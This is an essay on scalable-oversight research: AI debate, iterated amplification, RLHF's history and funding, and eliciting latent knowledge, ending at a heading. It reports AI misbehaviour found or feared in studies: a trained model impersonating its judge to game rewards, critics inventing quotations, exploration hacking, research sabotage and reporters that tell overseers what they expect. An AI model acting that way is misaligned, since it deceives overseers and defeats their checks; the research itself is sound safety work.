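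One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to seven. If she gives the correct count of four for 0 to 7, she must claim three for 8 to 15, which contains only 11 and 13. Bob disputes that half. Alice divides it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second count. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13, which is true, and one in 14 and 15, which Bob disputes. Alice says that 15 is prime, and she loses when the judge finds that it is divisible by 3.

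The judge only added small numbers and checked one of them. Because each round halves the range, a dispute about all the primes below a billion takes about 30 rounds. The same method works for long calculations. Alice states the result at the halfway point, Bob picks the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

Bob can do this only if he knows which half contains the mistake. The theorem assumes both players have unlimited computing power, so he always knows, but a real AI system might not.

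### The first experiments and the obfuscated argument

Language models were too weak for a proper debate in 2018, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit at the start, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels.

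These debaters were search programs that tried thousands of possible continuations, so the experiment did not show that a network would learn to play honestly. The debaters could also reveal only true pixels, a safeguard that will not always exist. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had replaced a debater who "thinks better" than the judge with one who "knows more".

OpenAI then tried debates between people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems. Their judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument without knowing the answer. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. Some avoided precise answers, so the researchers made debaters state explicit claims and objections. Others used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited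 them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. In these human debates, a teammate who had read only the earlier part played the copy.

They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A debater could build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim *F*. She chooses a statement *A* that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and she claims:

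1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic. She can divide each claim again in the same way, using new statements whose truth nobody knows. After *k* rounds there are 2ᵏ claims, and only one is false. After ten rounds, an opponent who picks a claim at random to challenge has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

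The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step holds up when checked. Barnes and Christiano found that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The honest debater might be suspicious of an argument because of experience with similar problems, but have no way to prove to a layperson that it was wrong.

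This greatly reduced what people could expect from debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters could verify with that power. Debate could still help people check arguments too long to check unaided, but not the enormous ones that the 2018 theorem seemed to allow. Experts are also often right to be 90% confident in something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

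### Debates about a hidden story

Once language models could argue fluently, researchers tested debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of argument by human debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Akbir Khan and colleagues had much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters were language models that could show the judge short quotations, and a program checked that each quotation came from the text. AI judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without help and 76% after a debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, a result the 2018 proposal depended on.

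Such experiments often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Consultancy can be too weak a baseline. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, mentions an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge as well as the debaters. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate judgements.

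*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem. Debate did better than consultancy. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped reliably only when the judge could not see the text, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

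Debates about a text hidden from the judge resemble some real situations. An AI system may have read a million lines of code that its supervisor will never read, and a good quotation can then settle a dispute. But these debates are a poor model of cases where the supervisor has all the information and cannot follow the reasoning, because there may be no sentence to quote and obfuscated arguments become much more dangerous. The hidden-text results therefore show mainly that debaters can find relevant evidence for a judge. They give weaker support to the claim that debate lets people check reasoning beyond their own ability.

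### What happened when the judge could see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that claim on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

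In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a critic with no advantage over the judge would add little. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This is awkward for the original theory, in which debate's power comes from many rounds. Either these problems were too simple to need many rounds, or the models could not use them effectively.

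*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, and its results are less encouraging than its title. Across five experiments, 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

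Debate clearly did better, but random guessing would be right half the time, and a supervisor who is wrong on more than four questions in ten is not yet a reliable source of reward for a powerful AI system. The participants started at a disadvantage, because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related subject that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain the difference.

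In 2018, Irving and his colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested combining several judges' votes. Carro's team tried this, and weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. It did not significantly help AI judges. Individually, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), was more favourable to AI judges. Models given the profiles of particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Whether an AI judge can stand in for a person seems to depend heavily on the model and the question.

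None of these experiments was designed to provoke the failure that worried OpenAI's researchers in 2020. Irving, who later joined the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the experiments since then have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. The institute explains in its series on debate that it made scalable oversight its alignment team's first focus, and it considers debate "among the most promising candidates". Through its grants programme, the Alignment Project, it has asked for more studies with human participants and for a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could use an obfuscated argument successfully. The institute appears not to have published results from human debates of its own.

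### A reply to obfuscated arguments

Theorists had meanwhile tried to design debates that don't require unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one who can use exponentially many. But the honest debater must be able to carry out a version of the reasoning that humans can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that this version can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

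The same three researchers responded to that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down too, and they repeat the process until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns a reward for showing that Bob's estimates were wrong.

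Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Take the false claim *F* again, which Alice defends with *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Bob can give each a 50% chance of being true. To earn anything, Alice must say whether his estimates are too high or too low, but she doesn't know either. She can only guess, so lying earns her close to zero on average. The researchers proved that Bob can always find suitable probabilities with computing comparable to Alice's.

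An honest Alice has a different difficulty, because small errors in Bob's estimates can compound. Suppose her proof has 100 steps and fails if any one is wrong. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has about a 90% chance. If Bob puts each step at 99%, his estimate for the whole proof drops to about 37%. He has seriously misjudged the conclusion, but Alice has hardly anything to challenge because he is almost right about every step.

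The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable, which means small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error about the conclusion. A programmer might make such an argument by providing many tests that together give strong evidence that the code works, even if Bob has doubts about any one of them. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence.

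If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Debate therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. That is a sensible way to fail, but a company would not keep using a method that rejected most of its model's good answers. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. One researcher who praised the proofs thought the protocol still did not solve the examples from 2020. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol and describes prover-estimator debate as progress on obfuscation.

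Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether models can learn to play this way by training a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts. Training led either to uninformative play or to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training finds. The experiment shows that good incentives are not enough by themselves. But it is weak evidence about what a much more capable model would learn, because both players were versions of a model with only one billion parameters, which sometimes failed even to state a valid probability before training.

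### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before anyone could rely on debate. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Here, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages that research, for example by inventing results.

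In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. A second copy answers the staff's questions but cannot run code. The company trains the system by prover-estimator debate and keeps training it during use. The table lists what the argument requires and how far the researchers had got.

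| Premise | Support in 2025 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training teaches the model to play the game nearly as well as possible | Fast solutions for games small enough to write out as a table | Evidence for large neural networks, and a way to tell whether a model is holding back |
| Good play leads to mostly true answers | Proofs about prover-estimator debate | Evidence that real research questions have stable arguments |
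| Human judgements are reliable enough | A plan for trial debates | Knowledge of people's shared biases, and of how much error is acceptable |
| The model stays honest in use | Continued training on the same game | A method for settings where even one mistake could be disastrous |
| Occasional mistakes cannot cause a catastrophe | The offline data centre and regular resets | A way to know whether a model would coordinate its mistakes |

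The most serious gap may be what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A model could deliberately avoid trying a strategy in training, such as using a good counterargument that it is hiding from people, so that training never reinforces it. They list several ideas for detecting this but say they do not know how to rule it out. Debate was supposed to make honesty the winning strategy, but that is of limited help if a deceptively aligned model can choose not to learn to debate well.

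Argument itself may also be unreliable. Much of a good scientist's judgement comes from experience and may be impossible to turn into steps that another person can check. A debater could also mislead by using one word in two senses in different parts of an argument. OpenAI used cross-examination to counter this in 2020, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

The researchers did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. Their sketch is still useful because it replaces the vague question of whether debate works with several narrower ones, such as how often research questions have stable arguments, which a funder can pay somebody to study. There is also now some evidence about the premise on human judgement, and Carro's 57.6% is not very reassuring.

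### Iterated amplification and Ought

Christiano's other proposal from this period, iterated amplification, also breaks hard questions into easier ones but does not involve a contest. Barnes described the two as closely related in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). It starts with a model *M*₀ that can answer simple questions. A person takes a harder question, divides it up, gives the parts to copies of *M*₀ and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model, *M*₁, to give the combined answer directly. The person can use *M*₁ to answer still harder questions, and the loop repeats:

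*M*ₙ₊₁ = a model trained to imitate (a person working with copies of *M*ₙ)

If every question has ten parts, then after six rounds the model does the equivalent of about a million small tasks, but the person never handles more than ten answers at a time. Researchers hoped the model would become far more capable than the person while the person still chose every step.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the loop in 2018 on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. It worked, but they replaced the person with a simple program that already contained the method for dividing each problem. Nobody had shown that people could divide questions for which no method is known.

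Ought, a nonprofit research group, took up that question under the name "factored cognition". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the approach as dividing a difficult task into subtasks, each of which a person can solve in a manageable time. In an experiment Ought reported in 2020, participants judged short arguments about film reviews. Each person saw only one step of an argument and never the review. Together they caught some of the false arguments by spotting implausible steps, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, so the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

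Ought later turned to Elicit, a tool that uses language models to find and summarise research papers, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Elicit kept part of the original idea, since a literature review divides fairly naturally into searching, reading and extracting. But an expert can check a literature review, so Elicit's usefulness does not show that people can supervise a system that understands more than they do.

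Critics of amplification, including Yudkowsky, had argued from the start that the danger might lie in how the parts interact. If a thousand clerks each carried out one line of a computer program by hand, every clerk could be honest and careful, but the program could still be a virus, and checking each clerk's work would not reveal it. Obfuscation causes a similar problem. In a reply below the *Debate update* post, Barnes explained that a bad way of dividing a question includes parts the model cannot answer, and that you can't always distinguish it from a good one without unpacking the entire tree. Buhl's team also left a version of this problem open in its safety case, because a research paper might contain errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

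### Has anyone trained a model this way?

Most experiments so far have used debate to help a judge, with a model that was already trained. The 2018 proposal was to train the model by debate, and Google DeepMind has now tried this with a fairly capable one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model roughly comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and never saw the official answers, which the researchers used only to measure the effects of training.

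In the ordinary version, a single player, Alice, wrote a solution, and her reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions exploited the judge by including text impersonating the judge or another participant. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received whatever share of the votes Alice lost. Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas the ordinary version peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training on the official answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary version and that result. The improvement of two percentage points is small, but it matters more that accuracy did not collapse, because developers would not know when to stop training on a question that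 nobody can check.

The researchers had to restrict Bob to make this work. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words solved that but may also have prevented him from explaining subtle mistakes. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply helped considerably in that case, which suggests that the later rounds can be worthwhile during training even though Elasky's team found no use for them afterwards. In a concurrent experiment by another group, the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with a solution first and attacked it in the final statement. The solutions still became more accurate, but the judge became worse at telling which were right.

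Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads players to manipulate the judge unless developers constrain them. Irving originally hoped that training would make both sides honest, but here it improved Alice's answers without making Bob honest.

No leading AI company has announced that it trained a released model by debate. Google DeepMind's run was a research experiment, as was Anthropic's 2023 work on debate. Debate training is slower and more complicated than ordinary training, and so far it has worked best in mathematics, where a company can usually check the final answer with a program, without a debate. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit pursuing a portfolio of neglected research bets, according to Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* says AI companies are increasingly likely to train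 models with methods like debate, and warns that on questions that are hard to verify, the models may become more convincing faster than they become more accurate.

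## Did money meant for alignment speed up AI itself?

Debate and amplification both require developers to train a network on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Christiano and Irving therefore worked first on RLHF, which they saw as a step towards those more ambitious methods. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT, and investment in AI was growing rapidly. People who care about alignment still argue about whether RLHF helped or hurt their cause, and about Open Philanthropy's decision to give $30 million to OpenAI, where much of the work took place.

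### How RLHF began and how it works

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on human evaluations, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with the method. When he started full time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered demonstrating the idea with a program that imitated human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

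Irving joined OpenAI that year, planning to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. An early attempt to use RLHF on a language model had looked unpromising, but his team completed its first such project in 2019. He then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to produce InstructGPT.

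Training InstructGPT began with people writing good answers to a range of prompts. Developers trained the language model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and people ranked them. From these rankings, developers trained a second network, the reward model, to give any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The scores predict which of two answers a person will prefer:

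*P*(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)])

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers maximise the average of

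*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)]

*π* is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards strange answers that the reward model rates highly but people would dislike, because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of answers people ranked.

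The reward model makes the method practical because people don't have to read every answer the language model produces in training. But the reward model also learns people's mistakes, which is why Christiano wanted to go on to amplification or debate.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed to give $10 million a year for three years in general support and have its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

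Open Philanthropy reasoned that alignment research would matter most if powerful AI arrived sooner than expected, perhaps within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by the time of the grant it knew of no clear disagreement.

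Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder was relying partly on advice from people who worked for the recipient, though these ties do not show that the decision was wrong.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it was comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it was providing. Its $30 million would have been 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders announced in 2015, but most of the pledged money never came. OpenAI's published total for the donations it received is about $130 million, and the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo cites about $133 million. Either total makes Open Philanthropy's share about 23%.

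The writer Ben Hoffman criticised the grant at the time in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), where he calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else from the grant, most obviously an endorsement of its claim to be a safety project. In hindsight the money probably did matter, since it was almost a quarter of all donations to OpenAI, but OpenAI could have benefited from the endorsement as well.

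It is much harder to say what Open Philanthropy got for its money. According to a participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman had offered the board seat as a friendly invitation and was not trying to sell it. The discussion also includes a warning that any one director's effect is hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

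Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work in 2017 was on advancing the state of the art, so its grant, though made for safety reasons, did pay for ordinary AI research. There is much less evidence that OpenAI would have made slower progress without the grant. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times the size of the grant, and the most expensive training runs came after that.

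### Ngo's charge

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) makes the fullest case that alignment researchers sped up AI. Ngo argues that they sped it up so much that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) lost most of its meaning. His evidence goes well beyond RLHF.

At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to build GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment researchers needed stronger models to study. In 2021, several researchers who cared about alignment joined WebGPT, a project to let a language model search the internet. One justification was that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT grew directly out of that project, and a researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

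Irving's move to DeepMind had a similar effect. The company's leaders had thought AI would need to learn in simulated worlds, and they had paid relatively little attention to GPT-2. In 2020, Irving and a colleague started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, a method that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected to fail because it "seemed too easy". In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic was creating a new and more useful kind of AI system to have something to align.

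Ngo adds that the "next thing" RLHF was supposed to lead to mostly never came. This is slightly overstated, since Google DeepMind has now trained a capable model using debate, but that experiment took place nine years after the first RLHF paper.

One person who replied to Ngo had helped test whether scores on safety benchmarks simply follow a model's general ability. They reported that about half of the benchmarks, including those for alignment with human preferences, were highly correlated with general ability. This correlation does not show that safety research made models more capable, but it means that a company can report progress on "safety" when it has only built a stronger model.

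The evidence that RLHF made models more useful is much better than the evidence that it made later AI arrive sooner, or that this was bad. People arguing about this history often treat these three claims as one.

### Did RLHF make models more useful?

OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no supervised fine-tuning. Ngo mistakenly gives the baseline as a fine-tuned model of the same size as GPT-3, probably because OpenAI's chart scores every model by how often labellers preferred it to that one.

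Christiano claimed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. Ngo disputed this by citing the InstructGPT result, in which labellers preferred a small RLHF model to the original GPT-3. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because supervised fine-tuning also improves on the original GPT-3. OpenAI's labellers did prefer the RLHF model to a supervised fine-tuned model of equal size, so the later training stages added something. Beth Barnes, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 update on debate, thought the small model was probably overfitted to the labellers' tastes. Ngo later accepted that this could make its advantage a good deal smaller.

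Two later OpenAI models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the answers people had rated most highly, and trained text-davinci-003 using a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the second model a real but modest improvement on the first. Someone who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed that the larger step came earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so comparing it with text-davinci-003 tests only whether reinforcement learning is a better way to use them.

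Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thought Christiano was underestimating RLHF. He pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, RLHF might determine whether a company can sell a chatbot. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

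Someone else suggested that RLHF mainly prevents terrible answers and does little to improve good ones. That would explain why benchmark scores barely changed even though companies found the method valuable. RLHF clearly made models more useful, but nobody has shown that ChatGPT needed it to succeed.

### Did it bring later AI forward?

ChatGPT brought a great deal of money and attention to AI, and by February 2023 analysts were calling it the fastest-growing consumer product in history. Habryka estimated that it had increased AI investment by about $10 billion, or 2–5% of a total he put at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano was willing to accept this estimate but thought the extra investment would bring very powerful AI forward by only a week or two. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole would bring it forward by one to four weeks.

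Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards building very powerful AI than most investment does, and he feared a race between Google and Microsoft. He also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Much later, Christiano added a footnote to his post guessing that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

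The two men's estimates for ChatGPT were guesses made within a few months of its release, and investment has since grown enormously. Ngo cites a figure of 39% for AI investment's share of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Both estimates were too low if ChatGPT set off even a modest part of that investment, but they may have been about right if companies would have spent the money anyway once GPT-4 came out.

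The main disagreement is about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought somebody certainly would have, and named John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if people had warned him that it would help companies sell AI. He added that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which he did not count because many of the same people worked there. The people whom researchers expected to do the work anyway were usually worried about alignment too. Ngo notes that people concerned about safety were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems developed in 2022.

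This weakens Christiano's defence, but it does not show that RLHF would have taken many more years. A company with a powerful language model and unhappy customers has an obvious reason to ask people which answers they like. For about two years before ChatGPT, Habryka argued that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As Habryka remembers it, Christiano doubted that the effect could be so large, because otherwise commercially minded researchers would already have been working on RLHF. Habryka turned out to be closer to the truth about the size of the effect, which is a reason to take his view of the timing seriously.

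Christiano considered the work on building larger language models a better target for criticism than RLHF. GPT-3 and Gopher needed enormous amounts of computing, and people concerned about safety helped argue for both. According to Ngo, Christiano had opposed Amodei's plan to scale up. One person who replied to Ngo estimated that the alignment community had sped up AI by at most two to four years in total, because companies elsewhere were already training larger and larger networks. The estimates range from a few days for one man's research to a few years for everything the community did, and nobody has a way to test them.

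### Was it bad?

Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and then did roughly the opposite, should not expect others to trust them with power because of their good intentions. That criticism could be fair even if the acceleration turned out to be harmless.

Christiano argued that delay has its own downsides because it creates an "overhang". If researchers avoid a useful technique for five years while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, whoever finally uses it can apply far more computing at once, and AI may improve too abruptly for anyone to respond. He also expected most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were close to being dangerous, so he thought extra years before then would help relatively little.

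Ngo finds this suspiciously convenient. People used the same argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, larger investments and greater public awareness of AI, until hardly anything remained that could slow progress down later. The supply of chips was the best candidate, but the investment boom has been expanding that too. A critic replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which is that if AI reaches a given level of ability earlier, the world has fewer chips at that point, so the next stage takes longer. Someone else answered that the dangerous stage now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in spending on chips, which would be about the worst possible timing. Nobody can settle the disagreement until AI reaches that stage.

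RLHF may also have been worth some acceleration if it helped alignment enough. Christiano thought researchers could not make much progress on harder problems until they had tried the simple solution and seen how it failed. Debate and similar methods also use much of the same machinery. But he acknowledged a serious miscalculation. He had expected those methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, and they turned out to need models about 100 times larger. This supports what he called the most compelling argument against the value of his work, that alignment researchers should have worked on other things until somebody else developed RLHF.

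Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, told Ngo that he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, and would change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had hardly counted the benefits. Today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can monitor it. Marks partly credited safety research for this, while Ngo thought most of what had gone better than expected was luck.

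Other commenters asked what would have happened if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of AI companies. One argued that Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have continued, perhaps more slowly, and that no head of a leading AI company would now be warning governments about extinction. Another replied that if the same people had refused to work on capabilities, alignment would probably have been further along by the time AI reached today's level. This commenter estimated that 90% of the people at Anthropic who might have done alignment research are working on capabilities.

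Without concerned researchers, RLHF might have come a little later and alignment research would have been much weaker. If those researchers had worked only on alignment, they would have had more time for it and less influence over the companies. Ngo's accusation is much stronger if we compare what happened with this second scenario, but somebody would have had to pay the researchers for that work.

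Some members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, knew that a model reasons better if it writes out its steps, and decided not to publicise the technique. Other researchers then published it. One of the members who had argued hardest for keeping it quiet now doubts that this made any difference, and is not sure they would do it again.

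## Has anyone found a way to make a model report what it knows?

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on a problem that he thought would remain even if debate and amplification worked perfectly. A model that understands more than its trainers may learn to give them the answers they would believe anyway and leave out what it has worked out. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a model to report what it knows. Nobody has solved it in the form ARC posed. Researchers have built detectors that catch many lies in models they set up to lie, but that is a much easier task.

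### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of traps too complicated for the owners to operate. A network called the predictor takes a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

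In some of these videos the diamond is safe, and in others a thief has taken it and left a picture of it in front of the lens. People would rate both kinds equally because they look the same. But the predictor must have accounted for the picture somewhere in its calculations, or it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. The owners could install more cameras, but they would then have to keep outdoing their own security system.

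ARC wanted the owners to be able to ask questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor's internals and train it to answer them. They could train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as clumsy break-ins, and would have to hope that it also answered truthfully in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. One, which ARC calls the "direct translator", puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", doesn't use that information and instead predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

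Let *z* be the predictor's internal state and *v* the video and actions that a person sees. For a question *q*, the direct translator answers *T*(*q*, *z*) and the human simulator answers *H*(*q*, *v*), where *H* stands for the way people reach conclusions. The training label is also *H*(*q*, *v*), because a person supplied it, so the simulator matches every label. If the person and the predictor are both right about every training case, *T*(*q*, *z*) = *H*(*q*, *v*) in each one, so the translator also matches every label and earns the same reward. If people mislabel a few cases, the simulator does better because it copies their mistakes.

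Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes the same difficulty using the example of a language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If developers train the model on corrected answers but mark even one false answer as right, the rule "say what the trainers believe" fits the data better than the rule "tell the truth".

### Builder and breaker

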